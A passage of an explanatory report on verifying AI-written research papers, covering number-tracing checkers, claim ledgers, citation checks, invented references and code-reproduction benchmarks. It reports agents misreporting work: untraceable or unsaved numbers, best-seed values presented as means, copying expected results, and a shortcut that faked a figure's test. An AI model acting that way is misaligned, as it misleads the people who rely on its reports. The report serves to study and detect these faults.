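The checker avoided certifying the wrong number here only because the true mean happened to be one of the decoys. If the paper had printed 0.872, the decoys would have run from 0.862 to 0.882, none of them would have matched anything, and the checker would have certified the wrong number. For a result this important, a person should open the summary file or average the five accuracies again, which takes a minute.

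### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

Across all the labelled results, the checker certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 97%. In the held-out papers, which the researchers had not used to develop the checker, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable.

However, the checker certifies few numbers. In the held-out papers, it certified only 23% of all results and about a third of the traceable ones. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable, an estimated 57% in the held-out papers and 72% in the others. It missed them for mundane reasons. For example, contexts get mixed up when a sentence reports several numbers, and decoys look as plausible as the real value when a paper has a large grid of similar results. Anyone who treated "not verified" as "false" would reject more numbers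 wrongly than correctly.

An AI model tends to make the opposite error to the checker's. Given the same evidence as the human labellers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. On results not used for tuning, the model and the checker both accepted 52 numbers, 51 of them traceable. A practical procedure is to accept the numbers that pass the checker, use an AI model to sort the rest, and have people trace the doubtful ones, starting with those that the paper's conclusions depend on.

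The researchers also ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6-Astra, 63% in papers by GPT-5.6-Sol, and 8% to 17% in papers by the other seven agents. These percentages are lower bounds on the share of numbers that can be traced, and the Astra average comes from just four papers.

The checker certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, even though the model had passed about 90% of the benchmark's integrity questions. The benchmark had only two or three questions per paper about traceable numbers, and the researchers' hypothesis is that these tested the headline results and missed problems elsewhere. When the researchers looked at 14 of the uncertified numbers, they found some that were traceable and some that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

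A certified number can also come from a flawed experiment, as in the invented skin cancer study, where every figure was traceable.

### How often people report inconsistent numbers

Human authors make reporting errors too. Psychology papers usually give enough detail about a statistical test for a reader to recalculate its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. For example, t(28) = 2.20 implies a two-sided p-value of about 0.036, so if the paper lists p = 0.01, at least one of the reported numbers is wrong.

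The program statcheck does this calculation automatically. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues applied it to roughly 250,000 p-values in a 2016 study. According to *Beyond fabrication*, about half of the papers had at least one p-value inconsistent with the reported test.

This finding is consistent with a low error rate for individual numbers. If a paper has 15 p-values and each has a 4.5% chance of being inconsistent, the chance of at least one inconsistency is about 50%. The finding is also not directly comparable with the results for agents, because statcheck only compares numbers within a paper. A t-value from the wrong experiment would pass if its p-value matched, and outsiders rarely have the files that would expose the mistake. The result is a reason not to assume that human papers are free of such errors, but it can't show whether agents make more of them.

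### Keeping the path while the agent works

Tracing a reported number back to its run afterwards is difficult, partly because the agent did not record which value it was reporting. Several systems avoid this problem by linking each number to its source as the agent works.

Data-to-paper is an early system for tracing reported numbers to the code that produced them. Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The system labels every number in the output of the analysis code. When a language model writes the results section, it must attach the right label to each number, and a program checks the match. If the model needs a derived value, such as a change of units, it writes a formula and the software does the arithmetic. A reader can then click from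 a number to the formula, the table, the output file and the lines of code that created the file.

A reader can't tell from these links whether the code does the right analysis. In ten papers for which the system chose its own questions, all the tables represented the analysis correctly, but two papers had fundamental errors. One had a faulty analysis, and the other had a correct analysis but drew conclusions that went beyond it. Major errors appeared in about 10% to 20% of papers when Ifargan and colleagues supplied a simple research goal, and in 90% when they supplied a broad goal that required comparing many models.

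*ScientistOne* uses a similar method. Its writing agent tags each sentence that contains a number with a line in the experiment log, and a program compares the two. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the program treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result.

This is a good record, but the test allows a difference of 5%, so an accuracy of 0.81 in the log could become 0.85 in the paper and still pass. The test also relies on the writer to name the right line in the log. If the writer named the line for the best seed, the test would accept 0.87 as the mean. The experiments covered only problems for which a fixed program calculates the score, so they don't show how well the approach works in fields without such a program.

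A more ambitious approach is to have the agent build the whole graph. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this while answering questions about data. Software records which variables each calculation uses. The model can attach a statement only to a variable that exists, and it must name the statements on which it bases any further conclusion. An AI judge could support 87.6% of the claims in the model's answers from the evidence the model left, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.4 working as a conventional agent.

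The software does not check whether a statement describes its variable correctly, so the model could still label the best seed's accuracy as the mean. A model can also link its statements to variables well and still answer poorly. A version trained without examples of complete analyses had better-supported claims (95%) than the full version, but scored 37.8 overall on the tasks, against 73.7 for the full version.

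*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) instead builds the graph from the logs of an ordinary agent. A separate AI model groups the logged actions and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In one demonstration, an agent analysed daily patterns of air pollution. A reviewer could trace the agent's main finding back through a plot and a table to the script, and see that the script had crashed and how the agent had repaired it.

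The advantage is that the agent does not have to report on itself. But unlike the log, which directly records what happened, the links are the second model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues present two demonstrations but do not measure how often the links are right, so for now the tool is mainly useful for helping a reviewer find the relevant part of a long log.

### Recomputing every number

The strictest systems require a short program for each number. In *PaperAnchor*, from November 2026, this program is the writing agent's recipe, which comes with a one-line description of what it calculates. The software runs the recipe and applies three rules:

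- The result must round to the number in the paper.
- The recipe must read raw data that existed before the writing session and has not changed since.
- The recipe must not contain the printed number or do its own rounding.

For the image encoder, a recipe that averages the five accuracies would return 0.8112. If the agent typed 0.87, the check would fail and give the agent the correct value.

The researchers compared this method with a hand check of 122 numbers, which found 16 errors. The recipes had caught 14 of them, with 27 false alarms, while a search for stored values had caught only 3. The recipes missed the other two errors because they calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. One recipe counted 14 data series when the correct count was 12, because two were variants of others. Similarly, a recipe that returned the highest of the five accuracies would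 support 0.87 as the "mean". Someone reading the description might notice the mistake.

It matters when the check runs. The researchers planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise them. Without the check, about three errors per paper remained, and offering it to the model as an optional tool made almost no difference. When the check ran automatically after each edit, no errors remained, even if the model was instructed not to weaken the paper's headline results. This was a favourable test, because every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe.

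Nguyen and Bagci (2026) built *ScientistCrew*, a team of 30 specialised agents that uses these recipes. They reproduced all 107 tagged numbers in one of its papers and all 926 in another. Two people then checked 618 numbers in five finished papers, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single agent working without it. The checkers found one wrong number, in a paper by the single agent.

The more common problem was overstated claims. In one paper, ScientistCrew wrote that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. On the two tasks that both systems attempted, each made an average of 1.5 errors per paper, although ScientistCrew generated about ninety times as much text. Two papers per system are too few to compare the systems reliably, but they suggest that recomputing the numbers does not correct errors in wording.

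### Claim ledgers

A claim ledger extends the tracing from numbers to statements by listing each claim in a paper with its evidence. In *ResearchLoop* (2026), each entry has an identifier, a type, the evidence that type of claim requires, and a status. Until that evidence is available, the paper may present the claim only as a hypothesis, a plan or something similar.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits AI question-answering systems and was written with help from Claude models. Its ledger links every sentence and table cell to a specific file and line. A program has confirmed every entry, but independent human approval is still pending. Human approval matters because a program can confirm that a line contains a number such as 0.87 more easily than it can check whether the sentence describes that line correctly.

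A ledger can also make an overly broad claim look supported. ScientistCrew's ledger had a well-supported entry about logistic regression, and the AI auditor accepted the sentence about linear classifiers because it was linked to that entry. Nguyen and Bagci therefore added a list of what the study had not tested. With this list, the auditor caught four of the five overreaching sentences that people had found, up from three. The researchers wrote the new rules after seeing those sentences, so the improvement still needs testing on other papers.

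*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) turns the ledger into a program. Authors enter their claims, evidence, assumptions and known objections in a formal language called LARA. The software then classifies each claim as justified, defeated, contested or a gap, meaning its support is incomplete. If an author later finds a problem and adds it as an objection, the software updates the status of every affected claim. It uses only what people or agents have entered, and it can't check whether a measurement is accurate or whether the formal version of a claim matches the sentence in the paper. If nobody enters the fact that 0.87 came from a single seed, the claim about the mean can remain "justified".

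## Tracing statements to the literature they cite

A paper's own numbers should be traceable to its runs, but many of its other statements rely on earlier publications. A checker tests these statements by following each citation to its source.

Suppose that the paper about the image encoder says that pre-training halves the number of labelled images an encoder needs, and cites a 2021 article. It also presents a method for choosing training images as its own idea. There are four things to check, in this order:

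| Check | Method | A problem it could find |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work exists | Search for the title in databases | Nobody ever wrote the 2021 article |
| Its details are right | Compare each detail with the database record | The article is real, but the listed authors did not write it |
| It supports the sentence | Read the relevant passage | The article found a saving of a fifth, and only for X-rays |
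| The new ideas are new | Search for similar methods, then ask an expert | A 2018 paper used the same method, and the new paper does not cite it |

A program can do most of the first two checks because they compare a reference with a record. The third requires someone to understand two texts. The fourth is the hardest because there is no citation to follow.

### Looking up the reference

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Their procedure had three stages:

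1. A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of the references.
2. A small language model removed entries that were not academic works. The program then corrected badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The program searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

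An unmatched reference may still be real, since databases miss some works and software garbles some titles. These problems existed before ChatGPT, so the researchers used the earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. This method can estimate how many references are invented across a whole archive, but it can't identify the fake ones in a particular paper. To find those, a person has to look up the unmatched titles.

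The lookup can also accept a fake reference. In the third stage, a reference passed if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. But Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Finding the work itself, or the publisher's record of it, is safer.

### How common invented references are

By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references in new arXiv preprints were invented. The estimates were 0.21% for bioRxiv, a biology archive; 0.27% for PubMed Central, which holds journal articles; and 1.91% for SSRN, an archive used mainly by social scientists. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

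Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. The arXiv papers in the sample average about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. Spot checks are therefore unreliable. If one of 30 references is invented, a checker who looks up five at random has an 83% chance of missing it.

Invented references also reach the proceedings of major conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports them in nearly 300 papers from three leading language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

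These studies cover the whole literature, most of which people wrote, often with some help from AI. The rate of invented references can be much higher when an AI system writes the whole paper. The *ScientistOne* audit examined 15 papers from each of five systems. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated*, up to 21% of a system's references were invented, while none of ScientistOne's 337 references were.

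The rate of fake citations depends on the model and the task. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation.

Models that can't search the web still struggle to give real biomedical references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports invented references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. The combined figure for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it answered only about half the time, so roughly a fifth of the references it gave were invented.

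### What publishers and arXiv have done

Existing checks stopped few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

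In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions show that they did not check a language model's output. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", and citations to non-existent papers are one example, according to CERN Courier (2026). Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. A ban may make authors more careful, but arXiv can only apply it when someone notices a violation.

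Some journals now screen references automatically. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, said in an interview with 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal's software flags references it can't find in databases. The journal rejects papers with inappropriate invented citations, even papers it had begun to accept. She added that current tools can't always recognise the most realistic fakes.

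Publishers have also retracted papers over fake references, though not consistently. Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by a journal's editors, who could not explain its fake references (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references*, 2026). But a Springer Nature journal had still not updated a paper a year after publishing it with a reference to a non-existent *Nature* article (Retraction Watch, *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference*, 2026).

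In July 2026, *PNAS* retracted a commentary in which most of the dozen or so references did not exist. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the commentary's writers had the PubMed identifiers of the works they wanted to cite, asked Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references, and did not check the output. An ordinary database query would have returned the correct records.

### Comparing the details

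A title search will accept a reference with a real title and the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example where the title and venue were correct but every listed author was wrong. The listed authors were all prominent in the field, so the reference looked plausible. That paper counts such cases as invented references, while Zhao and colleagues count only non-existent titles, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

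A program can catch these errors by retrieving the work's record through its digital identifier (DOI) and comparing each of the authors, title, year and venue with those in the citation. Some differences are harmless, such as giving the year of the preprint instead of the journal version. But a wrong author credits the wrong person, and a wrong identifier may send the reader to a different paper.

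Wrong details can be far more common than invented works in AI-suggested references. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that AI systems from mid-2025 had suggested and a human searcher had not found. Of these, 3% were invented, 64% were real papers with at least one incorrect detail, and 33% were correct. The best system, ChatGPT Deep Research, invented none and got every detail right in 78% of its references.

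### Reading the cited passage

A reference can be correct in every detail and still be attached to a sentence that the source does not support. The checker has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence, including the size of the effect, the population or data, and how certain the original authors were. In the image encoder example, the 2021 article is about pre-training and does report a saving, so a keyword search would probably miss the errors. Only a careful reading would show that the saving was a fifth, not a half, and that the article tested only X-rays.

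Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented references and harder to detect. There is less data on it, partly because each judgement takes a reader's time. In one evaluation of Kosmos, an autonomous research system, scientists examined 102 statements from three of its reports. Scripps AI Enablement reports that 79.4% of them, or about 81, were supported. Even if the statements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 86% with a sample this small. The scientists also judged whether each statement held up, which is not quite the same as whether its citation supported it.

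Older models without a search tool did much worse. A study published in *Nature* in February 2026 compared OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers before it writes, with models that relied on memory. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, invented citations about 78% to 90% of the time. Even when the models cited real papers, most of those papers did not support the claim, according to a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. That check used only the papers' abstracts, so it may have missed support in the main text. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

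### How much searching helps

Search already helped models identify cited papers in 2024, when Ori Press and colleagues introduced the benchmark *CiteME*. It asks models to name the work cited in a sentence from a machine learning paper after the citation has been removed. Models working from memory got 4.2% to 18.5% right. A GPT-4o agent that could search for and read papers got 35.3%, and people got 69.7%. These scores are now a historical baseline, since far more capable models have replaced GPT-4o and search tools have become standard. The more recent results for OpenScholar and ChatGPT Deep Research also suggest that search helps, but they come from different tasks and don't show how today's agents would score on *CiteME*.

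Models rarely invent references when they are given real records to choose from. In the experiments for *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten papers from a list to cite. On average, at most 1.2% of a model's citations in the first round were to something not on the list.

An ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what the part contributes, offers more direct evidence. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) presents a system that looks for new uses for existing drugs. Its two literature-search agents are Crow, which writes concise summaries, and Falcon, which writes detailed reports. To find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, Robin used Crow to review about 400 papers, proposed 30 drug candidates, and then used Falcon to evaluate each one. Scripps AI Enablement states that removing these agents "dramatically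 increases hallucinated citations" but gives no figures, so this is evidence for the direction of the effect, not its size.

Better search tools have not yet stopped invented references from appearing across the literature. Zhao and colleagues found that these references were still increasing at the end of their data, with the steepest rise beginning in mid-2024. They suggest that AI search tools may even have contributed by making it easier to generate citations automatically. A tool can only prevent invented references if the author uses it and the final text keeps the records it found.

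### Finding ideas that come from uncited work

Plagiarism software looks for similar wording, so it can miss a method that a language model has taken from someone else's paper and described in entirely new words. A better approach is to search for papers with a similar problem and method, then ask an expert to compare each one with the AI-generated work part by part and decide whether any overlap is standard practice in the field or the central idea of the earlier paper.

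Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel such ideas were. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased the method of an earlier work step by step or borrowed significantly from one. The documents did not acknowledge these sources. In separate experiments, automated detectors did poorly at catching model-written ideas that were deliberately plagiarised.

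The change of task matters because an expert asked for an impression of novelty may never search for the source. The experts could also have missed sources, so the other 38 documents were not necessarily original. However, "significantly borrowed" is a judgement, the sample is small, and the documents predate the agents of 2026. The result is a good reason to run this check, but not an estimate of how often current agents reuse ideas without credit.

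Reusing earlier findings is not a problem if the paper discloses it. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's first promising compound, Y-27632, through the system's literature search to a single paper, which they cited. That paper had already shown that the compound helps certain retinal cells clear away debris. Readers can therefore see that the effect was already known and that the new part was the proposal to use the compound against this disease.

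### Why a correct citation is not enough

A citation can pass the first three checks and still support a false statement, because the cited work may be wrong or may not be genuine research. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that produces fake or worthless studies for sale. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. An agent could quote and reference one of them without error.

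Citations may also make a language model less critical, so an AI reviewer may give a claim too much credit just because it comes with a reference. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, with and without citations. On average across the claims, adding a real or fabricated citation increased the rate of hallucinated answers in all seven models. In some conditions, however, a fabricated citation seemed to make certain models more careful.

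If a paper's main conclusion depends on a cited result, the checker should examine the evidence in the cited study and look for retractions, corrections and failed replications. For background statements, the checker usually only needs to confirm that the source exists and supports the sentence.

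## Running the saved code again

Tracing a number to the run that produced it doesn't show whether the run would produce it again. The narrowest test is to copy the saved code and data to a new machine, run the code unchanged, and compare the output with the paper. Even this often fails. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) puts the failure rate above 50% in some fields when the original data and code are available.

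### What has to stay the same

The new machine should match the old one in everything that can affect the result:

- Library versions: experiment code relies on software libraries, and a new version may change a default setting or remove a function.
- Hardware: different graphics processors (GPUs) may carry out the same calculation in a different order.
- Seeds: a program may have separate seeds for dividing the data, shuffling it and setting the initial weights. Fixing one leaves the others free.
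- Data: the web address of a dataset is not enough, because its owner may correct or extend it. The run record needs a copy or a fingerprint.
- Outside models: if the code calls a commercial language model, the provider may update or withdraw it. Saved responses let a checker repeat the rest of the analysis, but not the model's part in it.

Some failures have mundane causes, such as incompatible library versions. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a published package that failed on Python 3.13 because an old library for reading spreadsheets called a function that Python had removed.

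*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) reports that coding agents can frequently get a project working but often list its required libraries incorrectly, omitting some or adding unnecessary ones. An omission is easy to miss on the agent's own machine, where the library is already installed. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) therefore tests each project on a clean machine with only the default system packages, and counts the project as a failure if it needs debugging or extra libraries.

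Missing files and hard-coded paths cause similar trouble. A script that reads `/home/agent/data/train.csv` works only on a machine with that folder. Another script may need an intermediate file that an earlier version of the code created and the agent later deleted.

A checker who repairs such problems should not change the experiment itself. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) allows agents to change library versions, paths, outdated function calls and run settings, but not a script's scientific logic, and requires them to ask for help after two or three failed attempts at the same error. The permitted settings include the choice of model or dataset, which a checker should change only to match the run record.

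### Why the numbers can still move

Computers round most decimal numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and may combine their subtotals in whatever order they finish. Two runs with the same seed on the same machine can therefore differ slightly.

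Such a difference rarely matters when a program calculates an average, but it can matter when a program trains a neural network, because each training step starts from the weights from the previous step. A tiny difference can grow over thousands of steps until the network classifies a few test images differently. Many libraries have a setting that fixes the order of operations. This usually slows the program, and results may still differ between types of GPU.

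How closely a rerun should match the original result depends on the computation. A simple statistical analysis should reproduce every printed digit, but a trained network may reproduce its score only approximately.

### Setting the tolerance before looking

The tolerance is the largest difference the checker will accept as agreement. The checker should write it down before the rerun, because it is easy to excuse a gap after seeing it.

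Suppose a paper reports that a new method classifies 84.2% of 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 83.5% for an older method. The checker sets three rules in this invented case:

1. With the original seed, the accuracy must be within 0.2 percentage points of 84.2%, which allows for two images.
2. With five new seeds, the standard deviation must be at most 1 point, and 84.2% must fall inside the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain one further run 95% of the time.
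3. The claim to beat the older method needs, at a minimum, a five-run mean above 83.5%.

The rerun with the original seed gives 84.1%, which passes. The new seeds give 83.1%, 83.9%, 82.7%, 83.6% and 83.2%, with a mean of 83.3% and a standard deviation s of 0.46 points. For n runs, the prediction interval is:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 83.3 ± 2.78 × 0.46 × √1.2 = 83.3 ± 1.4

The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and allows for the uncertainty of estimating the spread from only five runs. The interval runs from 81.9% to 84.7%, so the reported 84.2% passes the second rule. The result fails the third rule because the mean is below 83.5%.

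The checker concludes that the code works and that 84.2% is a believable result for one run, but that the paper has not shown its method is better. The paper should report the mean and spread over several seeds for both its method and the older one. The checker has no grounds to accuse anyone of picking the best run, because if the six runs differ only by chance, the original has a one-in-six chance of being the highest.

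The decision would change if the paper had presented 84.2% as the mean of five seeds, because means vary less than single runs. Assuming the original runs had the same spread, the interval would be 83.3 ± 2.78 × 0.46 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 82.5% to 84.1%, and the reported figure would fall just outside it.

The limit on the standard deviation matters because an erratic experiment has a wide interval and so passes more easily. Using fewer runs also widens the interval, from about three standard deviations either side of the mean with five runs to about five with three runs. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the agent first rounds its result to the number of decimal places in the paper being tested and looks for a practically exact match. If there is none, it runs the code twice more and applies a 95% prediction interval based on the three runs. This saves computing time, but passing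 is weak evidence when the three runs differ widely.

### What AI research systems release

A checker can do all this only if the system's makers publish enough. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, screened 125 works and examined 24 runnable systems in detail. One person read each paper in full, along with its appendix and any available code, and recorded what the makers had disclosed:

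| Disclosed | Systems, out of 24 | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) | Try to run it |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) | Give the agent the same instructions |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 (67%) | Judge how much choice preceded it |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) | Repeat the random choices or compare the steps |
| A method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) | See how the system looked for earlier work |

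More systems released code than released the seeds or traces needed to repeat a particular run. This is still true without the five systems from outside AI research, since only 8 of the other 19 released seeds or traces. Ding and colleagues did not test whether any of the code runs, so their count of systems with code may include some whose code doesn't work.

They also looked for external checks on the systems' claims. Nine systems used their results to choose their next step. The survey counted this as externally validated only if a physical measurement or an independent checker, not the system's own score, decided whether a result changed the next hypothesis. Only CAMEO, a materials science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, qualified. Seven others relied on internal signals such as a benchmark score, and the only evidence for the last was its makers' own account.

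The counts of released files are the most reliable part of the survey. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first on 90% of the released files, but on only 60% of the entries for novelty checks and for selection.

### Testing whether a damaged record gives itself away

Even a complete record can be altered after the run, accidentally or deliberately. XScientist, a system from July 2026, stores hypotheses, experiments, failed attempts and claims as linked records with fingerprints of their contents. Luo tested whether its checks would detect damage to the records.

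The test began with 20 real runs of simple classification programs on a public breast cancer dataset. All 20 gave the recorded result again within a tolerance set in advance. Luo then made six copies of each record and planted one fault in each copy, for a total of 120 damaged records. The table shows how many of the 20 copies each check rejected:

| Planted fault | Rerunning the code | Comparing fingerprints | Checking the record's structure |
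|---|---|---|---|
| Altered code | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Altered result | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Missing code | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Circular link between experiments | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Link to a non-existent experiment | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong type of data | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Rerunning the code caught only two kinds of fault. It missed the altered code because the change was an added print statement, which didn't affect the accuracy. A rerun tests only the number it recalculates, so it can't show that the rest of the record is intact. Together, the checks caught all 120 faults and accepted all the undamaged records.

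However, Git, the standard program for tracking versions of files, also caught every fault, as did a simple fingerprint of the whole folder. Both compared the record with an intact copy kept elsewhere. XScientist also reports which rule a record breaks and where, but Luo did not test whether this helps reviewers. For most projects, a Git repository with a copy held by someone else would be a good start.

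Luo designed the faults and used one small dataset on one type of machine, so the experiment does not establish how often records get damaged in practice or how many natural faults the checks would catch. It also does not show that an intact record is genuine, because someone who controls the whole record can invent a history and calculate matching fingerprints.

### Agents that rerun existing code

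Rerunning code is tedious, so it is an obvious job for AI agents, but their success depends heavily on what they start with. An agent with the original code has to get it working, while an agent with only the paper has to write new code and fill in whatever the paper leaves out. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) treats these two cases as ends of a scale. Its benchmark removes varying amounts of code from a project.

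Progress has been fast on the easier tasks, where the code and data are supplied. *CORE-Bench* (2024) set 270 such tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Its purpose-built agent scored 60% on the easiest level. In December 2025 the benchmark's developers declared it solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with the coding agent Claude Code than with their own software. They also reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that the score rose when they corrected a few grading errors.

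The tasks came from CodeOcean, a platform for sharing runnable code, so they favour projects that already work. The result shows that agents can run a working package, but it doesn't show that they can repair any broken one. In *RECLAIM*, even the best agent failed on most papers that came with everything needed, though that study tested different models on different tasks.

An AI-generated result is easier to reproduce when it comes with a full run record. Writing new code from the paper alone is still worthwhile for important results, because new code is less likely to repeat a bug in the original.

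### Agents that work from the paper

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, asked agents to rebuild 20 machine learning papers from scratch and divided the work into 8,316 separately graded requirements. The models of the time did not outperform PhD-level researchers who attempted some of the same papers.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, is better evidence about writing than about reproducibility, and despite its name it does not test reproduction in this sense. It gave six research systems summaries of eight award-winning papers. The systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and produced 45 manuscripts. Human reviewers read the ten that had passed an automated review and flagged fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their assessments. But nobody validated the experiments behind the manuscripts, one of the systems doesn't run experiments,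 and two of the eight source papers argue for a position.

Social science offers a cleaner test, because many papers apply standard statistical methods to an available dataset. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) used 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced with the original code. Each agent received the data, a description of the methods and the tables with their numbers removed. It did not see the paper, because in early trials agents with access to the results often copied them. Anyone who asks an agent to rerun an experiment should hide the expected answer for the same reason.

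The best agent, GPT-5.4 with a tool called OpenCode, got the direction of an effect right for 91% of the coefficients it produced. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, and 43% were within 2% of the published value. These figures leave out the coefficients it failed to produce, about a fifth of the total. If those count as failures, it got the direction right for about 74% of all coefficients. It took an average of 35 minutes and $7.54 per paper.

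An AI model traced the discrepancies to their causes, and the most common was an incomplete description of methods in the paper. One paper did not specify which number in the data stood for Democrats. Claude Code guessed 100, while the best agent correctly guessed 200. Because all 48 papers had already passed a check with the original code, the agents' failures are not evidence against the findings.

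Specialised scientific software makes the task much harder. *PaperBenchX* (October 2026) has 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agent receives the paper, a specification and the simulation software, but no code. Experts first completed each task to make sure it was possible.

The benchmark also provides an example of a strict rerun. The evaluators delete all the agent's outputs, restore only its submitted files on a clean system, disconnect the network and start one script. They grade only what this script regenerates, so an agent gets no credit for results it saved or described. A task counts as fully reproduced if the weighted score across its requirements exceeds 90%.

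GPT-6-Astra did best, with 13 tasks fully reproduced and an average score of 59%. On 71 of the tasks, no agent fully reproduced the result. Across ten agents, the average score was 63% for building the model, 62% for running it and 43% for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. Even when an agent scored at least 80% on both building and running, it fully reproduced the result only 17% of the time. Average scores by field ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

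One way to improve these results is to train a model for the job. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Faraday, a fairly small model that directs a larger coding agent. In each task, Faraday had an hour and part of one GPU to reproduce a figure that the researchers had removed from a paper, usually by running a smaller version of the experiment. It scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from papers it had not trained on.

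Some of Faraday's advantage came from testing the claim. One figure showed whether an agent could reuse skills it had learned in a computer game. Faraday had its agent learn the skills first. Claude's best attempt supplied them in a ready-made library, so it could produce a similar-looking figure without testing whether learned skills transfer.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because an AI judge assigned the scores. Its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1). But the experts did not agree closely with each other either (0.30), and the researchers had chosen cases where two versions of the judge disagreed. A small-scale replication also can't confirm the exact number in a paper, only the pattern.

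Agents also make mistakes in managing their experiments. 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, describes two from PaperBenchX. GPT-6-Astra wrote an important antenna dimension into a settings file, but the dimension never reached the simulated antenna, so the simulations ran properly on the wrong design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash corrected the direction of an antenna's connection but submitted the work without running everything again. It scored 13.2% on the task.

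## Giving the same question to the same agent again

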